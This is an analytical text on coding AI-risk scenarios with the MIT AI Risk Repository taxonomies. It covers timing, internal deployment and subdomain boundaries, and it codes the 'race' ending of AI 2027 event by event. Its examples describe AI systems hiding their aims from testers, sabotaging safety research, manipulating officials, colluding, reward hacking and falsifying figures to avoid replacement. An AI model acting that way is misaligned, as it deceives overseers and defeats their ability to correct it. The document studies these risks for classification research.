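Fraud is almost always coded as post-deployment, since criminals need a system they can use. Governance failure is the only subdomain where pre-deployment is the most common code, though it makes up less than half of the codes there.

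Four of the subdomains with the most scattered timing codes (6.4, 6.5, 7.1 and 7.2) appear often in scenarios about advanced AI. In a typical scenario, companies race to build a powerful system, the government reacts too slowly, and the system turns out to have its own goals. "Other" will therefore probably be a common timing code for these scenarios, though this is an inference from lists of risks. In scenarios, the code should more often mean that a danger spans the phases before and after deployment than that its timing is missing.

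Slattery and colleagues suggest that the subdomains with mixed timing may contain risks that arise several times during development and deployment. Vague sources probably also contribute. About 8% of all coded risks have "Other" for entity, intent and timing, and these make up roughly a third of the risks with unclear or mixed timing.

Competitive dynamics and governance failure are also difficult to code for timing. Coding for timing requires a single system whose stage the coder can look up, and these risks often have no such system. A race between companies continues while one product is on sale and its successor is in training. A parliament's failure to pass a law affects dozens of systems at different stages.

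### Fault, action and harm

Yampolskiy used timing to mean when a system became dangerous. The repository defines it as when the risk "occurs", which could mean when someone introduces a fault, when the system acts, or when the harm occurs.

A risk's timing code can depend on whether the coder dates the fault or the harm. *ASTRA*, a taxonomy of AI safety risks for India (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), describes credit models that learn from people with city salaries and then misread the seasonal income of rural borrowers as erratic. The fault arises during training and affects how the model scores a farmer's application. The harm may come months later, when she has no money for seed. A coder would enter "Pre-deployment" if dating the fault and "Post-deployment" if dating the harm.

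The repository's examples don't make clear whether timing is based on the original fault or on the later action or harm. A coding error that leaves a model vulnerable counts as pre-deployment, even though an attacker may not exploit it until years after release, so the timing is based on the fault. The first draft's example of a post-deployment risk was the use of AI to create bioweapons, which is timed by the action or the harm. Most discrimination risks are coded as post-deployment, although biased training data is a standard explanation for them. The coders presumably chose whichever moment the source emphasised, as the rule about coding risks "as presented" required.

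Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations concerned with safety during development may find the 13% of risks coded as pre-deployment particularly relevant. But a fault introduced in training that causes harm during use may well have another code, so an organisation that read only that 13% could miss many problems it could have prevented.

A scenario coder can avoid the confusion by recording all three times. The table applies the repository's definition of deployment to four invented stories.

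| Story | Fault introduced | System acts | Harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credit model misjudges rural incomes | Before | After | After |
| A system hides its aims from testers and pursues them once released | Before | Before and after | After |
| Criminals use a well-made voice generator to impersonate relatives | None, unless missing safeguards count | After | After |
| A model in a private test damages another company's servers | Before | Before | Before |

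The second story resembles one in the repository's supplement, in which a misaligned system pretends to be aligned until it is free to act. "Other" would be a correct single code for it, but the three columns also record that the deception began before release, when testers could still have noticed it.

If the coder converts a scenario's three times back to one code by entering "Other" whenever the times differ, the scenarios will have far more "Other" codes than the repository does, because a one-line risk tends to mention only one of the three. The comparison would be fairer if the coder used one column, probably the harm, and named it whenever the results appear beside the repository's.

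### Systems that only their developer uses

The last story in the table has an odd result. A company outside the laboratory has suffered real damage, yet everything happened "before deployment".

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) treats this kind of use as a separate stage, internal deployment, in which a system is available only within the organization that developed it. This stage differs from development because the system is already doing useful work, and from external deployment because no customer has access. Internally deployed systems may have fewer safeguards than public ones and wider permissions, such as the ability to change the company's code or start training runs. A model can therefore be more dangerous at this stage than after its release.

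Other writers count internal use as deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, take their definition from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which lists use by the system's own developer as one form of deployment. They also examined over 20 passed and proposed US and EU legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than public or commercial release.

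Laws differ in how they treat internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, which is close to the repository's reading. Both acts still place separate duties on large developers that use their models "extensively" inside the company, though neither defines that word. The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use.

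"Pre-deployment" is the literal code for the invented story about the private test, because the repository's definition depends on end users and the test has none. "Post-deployment" is also defensible, since the model was running and its actions damaged a company that had no part in the test. The answer may also depend on what the coder considers the product. If a company sells a model and also runs private tests of agents built on it, the model has end users but the agents do not.

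The literal reading of the timing code becomes harder to accept as the harm in a scenario grows. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems for internal use, possibly for as long as those systems are in service. They describe two main dangers. One is that a system with hidden goals takes over much of the company's AI research. The other is that a company gains so much power from its internal systems that it disrupts democratic institutions. Under the literal reading, a coder would have to enter "Pre-deployment" even for the fall of a government if the company never released the system involved.

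A separate level for internal use would prevent this, but its lower boundary is unclear. Kwon and Casper point out that a model may move gradually from experiments to everyday work, with no single moment that counts as deployment. Coders may find it easier to ask two yes-or-no questions: could anyone outside the developer use the system at the time, and did the harm reach anyone outside? In the story about the private test, the second question has a clear answer whichever timing code the coder prefers.

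### Retraining after release

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the timing levels simplify how companies now develop models. Developers release a model, monitor it, retrain it and release it again, so the phases repeat. After the first release, a new fault can occur both after the old version is deployed and before the new one is.

A case that Aggarwal and colleagues describe shows the problem. Hackers pose as a data supplier and gradually add false loan records to a dataset that a lender's AI system trains on. Over time, the system begins to rate suspicious loans as low-risk, and the lender pays fraudsters. The attack took place after deployment if the coder is thinking of the lender's service, but before deployment if the coder is thinking of the particular version that learned from the false records.

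Coding by version would at least be consistent for products with numbered releases. It is less useful for internal systems, which have no customers who need a stable version. In Kwon and Casper's example, a developer assesses a system in January and then fine-tunes it daily throughout February. By March the system's abilities may have changed considerably, although no single change seemed important. Internal systems can also split into several variants that develop separately. A coder would then have no obvious version to choose, and should probably record when the fault arose relative to the harm instead.

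### Development, deployment and usage

Aggarwal and colleagues, who based some of their terms on the repository's, define timing as the stage at which a risk originates and distinguish three stages. Development covers faults from training, such as gaps in the data. Deployment covers problems that arise when an organisation introduces a system, such as a poor fit with local conditions. Usage covers problems that arise when people interact with the system, including relying on it too much or using it to spread disinformation.

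The three-stage version's definition makes clear which of the three times to record, and its middle stage separates problems in how a system is introduced from problems in how it is used. *ASTRA* includes a case in which schools cannot install an AI learning app because the state's tablets run an old version of Android. The app may have no fault, and the pupils have done nothing wrong. Under the repository's taxonomy, this case would probably be coded as post-deployment, the same as fraud, while the three-stage version's "Deployment" code identifies the decision that caused the problem.

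A risk's origin can still be hard to locate. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that when someone makes a malicious deepfake, the harm appears during usage but the root cause is the lack of safeguards in the design. Elsewhere they cite malicious use of generative tools as a risk that originates in usage. Two coders could reasonably use these views to justify different codes for the same story. The scheme also has no level for internal use, no published level for mixed or unknown cases, and no way to record when the harm occurs.

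There is also no evidence yet of how well it would handle scenarios about advanced AI. The first version covers education and financial lending, and excludes superintelligent systems that escape human control as too speculative for its purpose. It also leaves the causal codes out of its general list of risk categories, because assigning one timing to a whole category could create ambiguities, and reserves them for the databases of particular domains. A dated event in a scenario should therefore be easier to code than a heading such as "governance failure".

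For scenarios, the three stages are most useful in the column that records when the fault was introduced. The harm column still needs its own code.

### Stages are not dates

All these schemes define timing relative to a system's life. A post-deployment harm could happen next year or in 2060, and two harms with that code could occur in either order. A set of scenarios whose disasters are all post-deployment may therefore include both sudden crises and decades-long declines.

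When a story has more than one AI system, the same act can have two timing codes. Suppose a company already sells a coding assistant and uses it to help train a more powerful successor, and the assistant secretly inserts a flaw. This is post-deployment for the assistant and pre-deployment for the successor, so the coder has to name the system as well as the stage. Anyone who wants to compare how soon disasters occur should record the year or the elapsed time separately.

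## Domain codes

Coders who use the Domain Taxonomy work mostly with its 24 subdomains. The table condenses the definitions in the paper by Slattery and colleagues.

| Subdomain | Short definition |
|---|---|
| **1 Discrimination & toxicity** | |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | A system treats or portrays people unfairly because of race, gender or another sensitive characteristic |
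| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | A system shows users hateful, violent, illegal or otherwise harmful material, or encourages them to act on it |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | A system works less well for some groups because of its design or biased training data |
| **2 Privacy & security** | |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | A system leaks personal or confidential data, or infers private facts without consent |
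| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Attackers can exploit weaknesses in AI systems, in the tools used to build them or in hardware |
| **3 Misinformation** | |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | A system inadvertently misinforms people, who may then act on false beliefs |
| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalised content confines people to views they already hold and weakens their shared sense of reality |
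| **4 Malicious actors & misuse** | |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | People use AI for mass disinformation, spying, censorship or propaganda |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | People use AI to create or improve weapons, including malware, or use weapons to cause mass harm |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | People use AI to cheat, blackmail, impersonate or humiliate others for personal advantage |
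| **5 Human-computer interaction** | |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Users trust a system too much, grow attached to it, or use it where it is unfit |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | People hand key decisions to AI, or AI decisions reduce their control over their lives |
| **6 Socioeconomic & environmental harms** | |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Power and resources collect among those who own or can use powerful AI |
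| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Automation removes jobs, worsens them or makes workers more dependent on employers |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI output undercuts the income and standing of people who do creative or skilled work |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Developers or states race each other and become likelier to release unsafe systems |
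| 6.5 Governance failure | Regulation and oversight fail to keep up with AI |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Building and running AI uses energy and materials and damages the environment |
| **7 AI system safety, failures & limitations** | |
| 7.1 AI with goals that conflict with human ones | A system acts against ethical standards or against what its designers or users want |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | A system has abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could lead to mass harm |
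| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | A system makes errors or breaks down in conditions it cannot handle |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | People cannot understand a system's decisions well enough to trust them, correct them or assign blame |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | People may mistreat AI systems that might be able to feel |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Several AI systems interact in ways that produce conflict, collusion or spreading failures |

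### One code for risks that fit several subdomains

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks belong to more than one domain. AI-generated disinformation, in their example, fits both domain 3 and domain 4. When they coded the database, though, they put each risk only in "the single most relevant category" and had no "Other" category for mixed cases.

The paper doesn't explain how to judge relevance. A coder might choose the subdomain that the source discusses at greatest length, the one with the worst harm, or the one that starts the chain of events. These are usually the same subdomain for a one-line risk, but they can differ in a longer scenario. Suppose a company sells an AI companion to lonely people, who come to trust it and tell it their secrets. A thief exploits a weakness in the software, steals the conversations and blackmails the users. Most of the story may be about the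 attachment (5.1), but the weakness belongs under 2.2, the exposed secrets under 2.1 and the blackmail under 4.3. The definition of 5.1 makes the choice harder because it includes malicious actors who exploit users' trust.

According to a note in the supplement, some risks have only a domain code, so a coder who is unsure whether to choose subdomain 4.1 or 4.3 could enter only domain 4. That wouldn't help with the companion story, whose four candidate subdomains come from three domains.

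Giving each entry only one code makes the percentages easy to read, because each risk counts once, and saves a lot of work in a database of over 1,700 entries. However, a subdomain that is often present but seldom the main subject will look rarer than it is.

### How the list reached 24

The team began with the 20 subcategories in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of language-model risks and revised them in three rounds. The supplement lists the subcategories after each of the first two rounds and describes the changes made in the third.

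| Stage | Domains | Subdomains | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | 6 | 20 | Starting point |
| After round 1 | 7 | 24 | Safety domain, competition and governance failure added |
| After round 2 | 7 | 22 | Autonomous weapons dropped, misrepresentation merged with discrimination |
| After round 3 | 7 | 23 | Dangerous capabilities split from conflicting goals |
| Later | 7 | 24 | Multi-agent risks added |

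Weidinger and colleagues marked ten of their subcategories as observed and ten as anticipated, but the finished MIT taxonomy doesn't include these labels. Someone comparing scenarios may want to restore them to distinguish stories that extend a familiar harm from stories about a harm nobody has seen yet.

In the first round, one author coded 100 risks. The team then created the seventh domain, for AI system safety and failures, and put attacks on AI systems in the privacy domain as subdomain 2.2.

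The new domain had a subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, which identify and attack targets without human oversight. The team removed this subdomain after the second round, though the list of changes does not include the removal. The label of subdomain 4.2, which had covered weapon development, now read "weapon development or use", and its current definition includes these weapons as an example. The team presumably merged the old subdomain into 4.2, which moved autonomous weapons from a domain about how AI systems behave to one about how people use them.

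The record of the second round also describes AI welfare as a new subdomain, although the first round's list already contained "AI sentience and rights". The team justified placing it in the safety domain by arguing that "safety" could mean protecting AI systems from people as well as protecting people from AI systems.

The same author then coded the remaining 577 risks, so one person applied the domain codes to all 777 risks in the first version. After feedback from the other authors, the team split subdomain 7.1, which had combined how a misaligned system behaves with the abilities a system has, such as persuading people or obtaining weapons. The abilities became subdomain 7.2.

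The team added multi-agent risks (7.6) after these rounds, but the supplement does not explain how. Its description of 7.6 draws heavily on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Cooperative AI Foundation staff wrote with researchers from universities and industry, according to the foundation's *New Report*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes miscoordination, in which AI agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, from conflict and collusion, and names seven factors that can lead to them.

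Subdomain 7.6 overlaps with the others because it is defined by how many systems take part, whatever the harm. The team put every risk it coded from the multi-agent report there. Yet the supplement's description of 7.6 includes military escalation, which could go under 4.2, and security weaknesses, which resemble 2.2. None of the first 60 documents in the database has a risk under 7.6, perhaps because none of them discussed interacting systems or because nobody went back to recode them. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page still lists 23 subdomains, without 7.6, so an incident in which trading agents collude would have to go under another subdomain.

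### False information with and without malice

Slattery and colleagues explicitly reserve 3.1 for false information that arises by accident and place disinformation, which people spread on purpose, in domain 4. If a chatbot with old records sends voters to a polling station that has closed, the code is 3.1. If a party's staff deliberately use the chatbot to write thousands of messages with the wrong address, the code is 4.1. The code depends on the motive and not on what the voters lose, which is the same in both cases.

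The rule helps less when the source doesn't give a motive. About a third of the risks in 3.1 have intent "Other", compared with 11% in 4.1, which suggests that coders tended to use 3.1 unless the source mentioned malice. In 3.1, 9% of the risks are coded as intentional, even though the definition includes the word "inadvertently". Some of these may be mistakes, but the domain and intent codes also use different tests. If a company sells a chatbot that it knows invents medical advice, 3.1 fits because the company isn't trying to hurt anyone. But the company expects the harm, so the risk is intentional under a literal reading of the intent code.

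A story about a system that lies for its own purposes belongs in 7.1, whose definition includes deception as a way a system may pursue its goals. The story fits poorly in the subdomain for inadvertent falsehoods, because the system lies deliberately, and in the one for people using AI to deceive, because no person is using it that way.

Within domain 4, the supplement mentions phishing with a relative's cloned voice under 4.1 and scammers who impersonate a trusted contact under 4.3, though these may well be the same crime. Purpose is a better test than size for choosing between the two codes. The definitions support this, since 4.1 covers manipulating politics, opinion or behaviour, and 4.3 covers seeking personal advantage. The subdomain names contrast "at scale" with "targeted", but a gang can use AI to send a million messages and tailor each one to its recipient.

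### Weapons, capabilities and goals

The supplement places a risk of mass harm in domain 4 if people direct the AI system, and in 7.1 if the system uses its abilities to pursue its own goals. The table applies this distinction to an invented AI system that can design toxic chemicals.

| Story | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers discover the ability before anyone has used it | 7.2 | The ability itself is the subject |
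| A terrorist group uses the system to plan an attack | 4.2 | People direct the system |
| The system arranges a poisoning to stop its own replacement | 7.1 | The system acts on a conflicting goal |
| The system mistakes a poison for a medicine and patients fall ill | 7.3 | The system fails at its task |

Code 7.2 could apply to all four, because its definition includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and failures, which between them cover the other three codes. A scenario coder would do better to use 7.2 only when a story is about an ability that nobody has yet used to do harm. This matches the team's reason for the split, which was to separate abilities from behaviour.

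The repository's own data follow that distinction only loosely. In 7.2, 67% of the risks are coded with AI as the entity and "intentional" as the intent. An ability can't be intentional unless someone has a purpose for it, so many of these entries probably describe systems using their abilities, which 7.1 also covers. Alternatively, coders may have taken skills such as deception to imply a purpose even before the system uses them.

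The two published definitions of 7.1 add to the uncertainty because they reverse cause and effect. In the paper, misaligned behaviour may result in a system using dangerous capabilities. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, the behaviour may result from using those capabilities. A coder who wants to record the initial cause would choose 7.1 under the first definition and might choose 7.2 under the second.

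Slattery and colleagues put the risks of autonomous weapons in 4.2 because they treat these risks in most cases as "purposeful decisions made by humans controlling the weapons". They accept that such weapons can also fail as other AI systems do and cause harm that their operators never intended.

Suppose an army sends drones against a column of tanks, and the drones' software mistakes school buses for armoured vehicles. This scenario gets code 4.2 under the general rule but 7.3 under the exception for failures. On balance, 7.3 seems better because nobody chose the buses as a target. A critic of these weapons could reply that the real cause was the decision to let software choose targets, and that 7.3 treats a military decision as a technical fault. The codebook should settle this in advance because many war scenarios depend on this kind of mistake.

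The name of domain 4 can also mislead readers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the domain as intentional misuse by "bad actors", but the paper's supplement also includes the use of dangerous capabilities by "legitimate" actors, such as state intelligence or military agencies. Coders can therefore enter 4.2 for an army without deciding whether the army is in the right, but a reader who sees only "Malicious actors" in a table of results will not know this.

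### Losing control

Slattery and colleagues list "loss of control" in their introduction among the areas the taxonomy covers, but no subdomain has that name. Most of the subject falls under 5.2 (loss of human agency) or 7.1 (conflicting goals).

The paper has no rule for choosing between 5.2 and 7.1. Judging from the definitions, the useful test is whether the system works against what its designers or users want. In an invented case, a farmers' cooperative lets an AI system decide what its members plant. The system decides well, but after ten years nobody remembers how to plan a season, and the members can't switch it off without risking a harvest. The system's goals don't conflict with the members' goals, so the code is 5.2. If the system learns that the members plan to replace it and falsifies the yield figures to seem indispensable, the code is 7.1.

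A third version is harder to code. The developer rewards the system for how often farmers consult it, and it learns to give its advice in small pieces so that they have to keep asking. The system has no plan to stay in control, and the developer got the behaviour that was rewarded, but the farmers still become more dependent than they need to be. Code 7.1 is defensible because its definition includes reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Codes 5.1 and 5.2 are also defensible, since both definitions mention lost autonomy. A codebook could give 7.1 precedence whenever the text shows a conflict of goals. That rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would help coders code stories consistently.

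Gradual loss of control may also overlap with domain 6. The supplement's description of 5.2 includes organisations handing control to AI systems to stay competitive, which is close to 6.4, and the resulting job losses, which are close to 6.2.

### Power and the means of getting it

Stories about authoritarian governments can fit either subdomain 4.1 or 6.1. The supplement mentions surveillance and censorship under both, and describes how AI may help rulers keep or increase their power (4.1) or lead to a totalitarian regime (6.1). The definition of 4.1 focuses more on what someone does with AI, and that of 6.1 on who ends up with the power and resources.

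If an interior ministry uses AI to read private messages and arrest the organisers of a protest, the code is 4.1. If the scenario continues until no opposition party can function, 6.1 also applies, and a coder who can enter only one code must leave out either the method (4.1) or the result (6.1). If a company comes to own the only AI system able to run a country's hospitals, without spying on anyone, only 6.1 applies.

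Subdomains 6.1 and 6.2 both mention inequality in their definitions, but they are easier to separate. Subdomain 6.1 is about ownership of AI and access to it, while 6.2 is about work. A story in which a few companies grow rich by replacing their staff with AI still fits both.

### Conditions, properties, acts and harms

Many of these boundary problems arise because several subdomains are not consequences, though Slattery and colleagues describe the Domain Taxonomy as capturing "consequent harms". The table sorts the clearer cases by what their definitions describe. This sorting is an interpretation, and some of the other subdomains would be hard to place.

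| Kind | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| A condition of industry or government | 6.4 Competitive dynamics; 6.5 Governance failure |
| A property of an AI system | 7.2 Dangerous capabilities; 7.4 Lack of transparency |
| Something people or systems do | 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 Misuse; 7.1 Conflicting goals |
| A harm to people or the environment | 1.1 Discrimination; 2.1 Loss of privacy; 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs; 6.6 Environmental harm |

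Some domain codes can apply before any harm has occurred. A race between two companies makes harm more likely but has not yet hurt anyone, and its definition refers to the later release of unsafe systems. Similarly, a model with dangerous capabilities may sit unused on a server. The definition of environmental harm, however, applies only once the harm has happened.

One answer to this criticism is that the team uses a broader description, "hazards and harms", elsewhere in the paper. A hazard is a source of danger, which includes a race or a weak regulator. Mixing the two is also practical, because a regulator who wants to prevent accidents needs to know about races and gaps in the law. A list of final harms alone would put a cyberattack and a faulty brake under the same heading if both killed people. These are good reasons to include both hazards and harms in the list, but they don't justify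 the single-code rule, because a hazard and the harm it leads to aren't alternatives and can both be present.

Suppose two companies race to sell an AI pilot for ferries. The winner skips tests in fog, the transport ministry has no power to demand them, and a ferry runs aground and spills its fuel. Subdomains 6.4, 7.3 and 6.5 all describe the story correctly, and arguably 6.6 does too. Because several codes fit, a coder choosing one has to decide which part of the story to keep, rather than which description fits better, as when choosing between 1.1 and 1.3 for a biased hiring system.

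The AI Incident Database offers some evidence that classifying events underrepresents conditions such as competition and weak regulation. Of its 988 coded incidents, 948 fall in domains 1 to 4 and 7. If each incident has one domain, that leaves 40, or 4%, for domains 5 and 6 together, while domain 6 alone holds 19% of the repository's risks. The single-code rule is not the only possible cause, because news reports about a failure may seldom mention these conditions and an automatic classifier assigned the codes. But a researcher who codes scenarios by their most dramatic event could expect a similar result, even for a story written to show the dangers of an AI race.

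### Domain codes that imply causal codes

Some domain codes already contain much of the information that the causal codes are meant to add. The table shows the most common combination of entity and intent for each of seven subdomains.

| Subdomain | Commonest entity and intent | Share of its risks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Human, Intentional | 77% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons, and mass harm | Human, Intentional | 75% |
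| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Human, Intentional | 69% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence | Human, Intentional | 68% |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | AI, Unintentional | 64% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | AI, Unintentional | 55% |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and worse jobs | Human, Intentional | 25% |

About 77% of fraud risks are both human and intentional, compared with 23% of all coded risks. This is expected, because the definition of 4.3 covers people who use AI to gain an advantage over others, and an accident can hardly meet it. Slattery and colleagues interpret the large share of intentional risks in domain 4 and similar subdomains as a sign of concern about deliberate misuse. That share mostly reflects how the team defined the domain, though the number of misuse risks in the literature could show such concern.

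The rule against inference may explain why intent is coded "Other" for 17% of the risks in 4.3. If a source lists "deepfake scams" without mentioning a scammer, it states no intent, so the rule leads to "Other". But recognising a scam requires assuming that someone meant to deceive, so the coder would have inferred intent for the domain code and then declined to infer it for the causal code.

The domain code for inequality and jobs (6.2) gives very little information about the cause, so the entity and intent columns are worth filling in. A company may dismiss staff to save money, or an entire trade may shrink without anyone planning it.

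Because the definitions of the misuse codes largely imply intent, a researcher learns little from finding that misuse scenarios are nearly always intentional. The overlap is more useful for checking the coding. A scenario coded as both fraud and "Unintentional", or as both 3.1 and "Intentional", is worth rereading. The coder may have made a mistake, or the combination may be correct, as when a company knowingly sells false medical advice.

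## Coding a whole narrative instead of a single risk

One exploratory search found no published study that codes whole AI scenarios with either of the repository's taxonomies, though it could easily have missed a thesis or working paper. Without such a study, nobody can say from experience which way of coding a scenario works best. Three procedures seem possible, and trying all three on the same story at least shows what each leaves out.

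### Why the unit matters

Slattery and colleagues give "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" as an example of a repository entry. It describes one harm and one way for that harm to come about, so a coder has few choices to make. A scenario combines many such risks, and each may make the next possible. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository could not capture interactions between risks. This omission matters little for a list of separate entries, but it matters more for a scenario because those interactions make up most of the plot.

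The meaning of a code also depends on what is being coded. The entity code "Human" on a one-line risk means that people cause that risk. On a forty-page scenario, it could mean that people set events in motion, caused most of what went wrong, did the worst damage, or had the last chance to prevent it.

Narratives are also difficult to code because the narrator may report events without saying what caused them. Suppose a scenario ends with a ministry renewing its contract for an AI system in March and hospitals no longer answering their phones by autumn, and the narrator blames neither the ministry nor the system. Under the "as presented" rule, coders would code both entity and intent as "Other", and they could end up giving a whole collection of well-written scenarios the same two codes. Coders who infer a cause instead need limits on what evidence they may use.

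### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The scenario is a good test because it is long, dates most of its events and has two endings. This example uses the "race" ending and the part of the story before the endings divide.

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal an AI system called Agent-2. The theft intensifies a race between OpenBrain and DeepCent, China's leading AI company. OpenBrain trains a later system, Agent-4, mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, and it ends up with different aims from those the company wrote down for it. In September, the company finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. A committee of managers and officials hears that DeepCent is only two months behind and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

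Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. American politicians and generals come to depend on Agent-5's advice. Agent-5 makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the two design a system, Consensus-1, that kills almost everyone in 2030.

The three procedures need the same text but produce different kinds of data.

| Procedure | Input | Steps | Output | A question it can answer |
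|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole story | The text and a rule for choosing the main cause and harm | Read to the end, then code once | One row with four codes | How many scenarios end with an AI system harming people deliberately? |
| Event by event | The text and rules for splitting it | List the events in order, then code each one | One row per event | Who acts first, and what usually comes before a takeover? |
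| Checklist | The text and a threshold for "present" | Look for a passage that fits each of the 24 subdomains | 24 yes-or-no answers | Which subdomains never appear, and which appear together? |

The codes for *AI 2027* below are illustrative. Neither the MIT team nor Kokotajlo and colleagues assigned them, and no second coder has checked them.

### One set of codes for the whole story

A coder who looks for the main cause of the main harm will probably concentrate on the killing in 2030. Consensus-1 carries it out intentionally, long after its release, in pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones. The coder would therefore record "AI", "Intentional", "Post-deployment" and subdomain 7.1.

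Another coder might apply the repository's rule for mixed cases and enter "Other" for entity, intent and timing, followed by 7.1 for the subdomain. People and AI systems both cause the disaster. Nobody at OpenBrain wanted Agent-4 to have its own aims, but the killing is deliberate. Some of the decisive events happen before the systems involved have outside users, and others happen afterwards.

Both coders followed the published instructions, but they disagree on three of four codes. The disagreement also affects any comparison with the repository. About 5% of its coded risks have the first coder's combination of causal codes, while the second coder's combination groups an unusually detailed scenario with many vague entries.

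The first coder's approach is more useful, but the resulting row describes little more than the last chapter. The same row could describe a story with no theft, race or vote, in which an AI system escapes from a laboratory one night and releases a virus the next morning. A government would have to do quite different things to prevent each disaster.

The row also depends on where the scenario ends. By late 2029 in *AI 2027*, most diseases have cures, poverty has ended and America and China have made peace. If the scenario had ended there, before the massacre, the coder might have chosen 5.2 for the loss of human control or 7.6 for the bargain between the AI systems. Scenarios with different end dates could therefore seem to disagree about the danger only because some end earlier.

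Coding the whole story is still the quickest procedure, and it produces output in the repository's format. It suits a large collection of scenarios if the researcher only wants to know how they end.

### Codes for each event, in order

For the second procedure, the coder splits the story before assigning any codes. This version has eight events.

| | When | Event | Entity | Intent | Timing | Subdomain |
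|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2027 | Chinese spies steal Agent-2 | Human | Intentional | Pre-deployment | 2.2 |
| 2 | By September 2027 | OpenBrain's training gives Agent-4 aims that the company did not choose | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment | 7.1 |
| 3 | September 2027 | Agent-4 sabotages safety research | AI | Intentional | Pre-deployment | 7.1 |
| 4 | October 2027 | The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment | 6.4 |
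| 5 | November 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 | AI | Intentional | Pre-deployment | 7.1 |
| 6 | December 2027 to 2028 | Officials hand decisions to Agent-5, which manipulates them | Other | Other | Post-deployment | 5.2 |
| 7 | 2028 to 2029 | Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart agree to create Consensus-1 | AI | Intentional | Post-deployment | 7.6 |
| 8 | 2030 | Consensus-1 releases biological weapons | AI | Intentional | Post-deployment | 7.1 |

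People cause three of the first four events, but none of the last four alone. This shift from human to machine decisions is arguably the main subject of the scenario, and only this procedure records it. The table also shows that the first deliberate act is human.

Five events count as pre-deployment because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2, Agent-4 and, at first, Agent-5 for itself. A similar timing problem arises within the story, where OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment but defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British learn nothing about the new systems.

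The procedure's biggest weakness is that its results depend on how the coder splits the story into events. In the table, AI systems cause four events and people cause three. The table omits an event from November 2027, when OpenBrain and the President refuse a Chinese offer to pause the race. Including it makes the count four each. If the coder also includes the cyberattacks that the President orders after the theft, people lead by five to four, and the story's most common entity changes from "AI" to "Human".

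Long scenarios also produce more events than short ones. If a researcher adds up the events from thirty scenarios, a few detailed ones could dominate the total, much as frameworks that split their subject into many separate risks dominate the repository's risk percentages. Calculating percentages within each scenario and then averaging them would avoid this.

Conditions that last for years are easy to miss. The race with China influences almost everything OpenBrain does, but it appears in the table only once, as the code for the vote. The difficulty of understanding Agent-4's thinking does not appear at all, because it is never an event. The table also puts the vote before the design of Agent-5 without recording that the vote made the design possible. An extra column could list the earlier events each event depends on. For example, event 5 depends on event 4, which depends partly on event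 1, because the theft helped DeepCent stay close behind.

### A checklist of subdomains

In the third procedure, the coder ignores the order of events and, for each subdomain in the Domain Taxonomy, looks for at least one passage in which that hazard or harm occurs. The race ending, including the shared opening, has passages for 17 of the 24 subdomains.

| Subdomain | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2.2 Attacks on AI systems | Spies steal Agent-2 |
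| 3.1 False information | Agent-1 often tells researchers what they want to hear |
| 4.1 Disinformation at scale | Chinese and Russian propaganda bots work on American opinion |
| 4.2 Weapons and cyberattacks | America and China build new drones and missiles with the help of AI |
| 5.1 Overreliance | One American in ten considers an AI system a close friend |
| 5.2 Lost human agency | Officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations |
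| 6.1 Concentrated power | OpenBrain controls a fifth of the world's computing power |
| 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs | Agent-5 replaces many workers |
| 6.3 Devalued human effort | People realise that they are obsolete, and managers only pretend to manage |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | OpenBrain and DeepCent race each other |
| 6.5 Governance failure | The committee trusts evidence that Agent-5 has arranged for it |
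| 6.6 Environmental harm | Factories and solar panels cover prairies and icecaps |
| 7.1 Conflicting goals | Agent-4 and its successors work against people |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | Testers find that a public model could help amateurs design a biological weapon |
| 7.3 Lack of capability | The AI agents of 2025 bungle everyday tasks |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency | Agent-4 reasons in a form that neither people nor Agent-3 can read |
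| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | American and Chinese systems collude |

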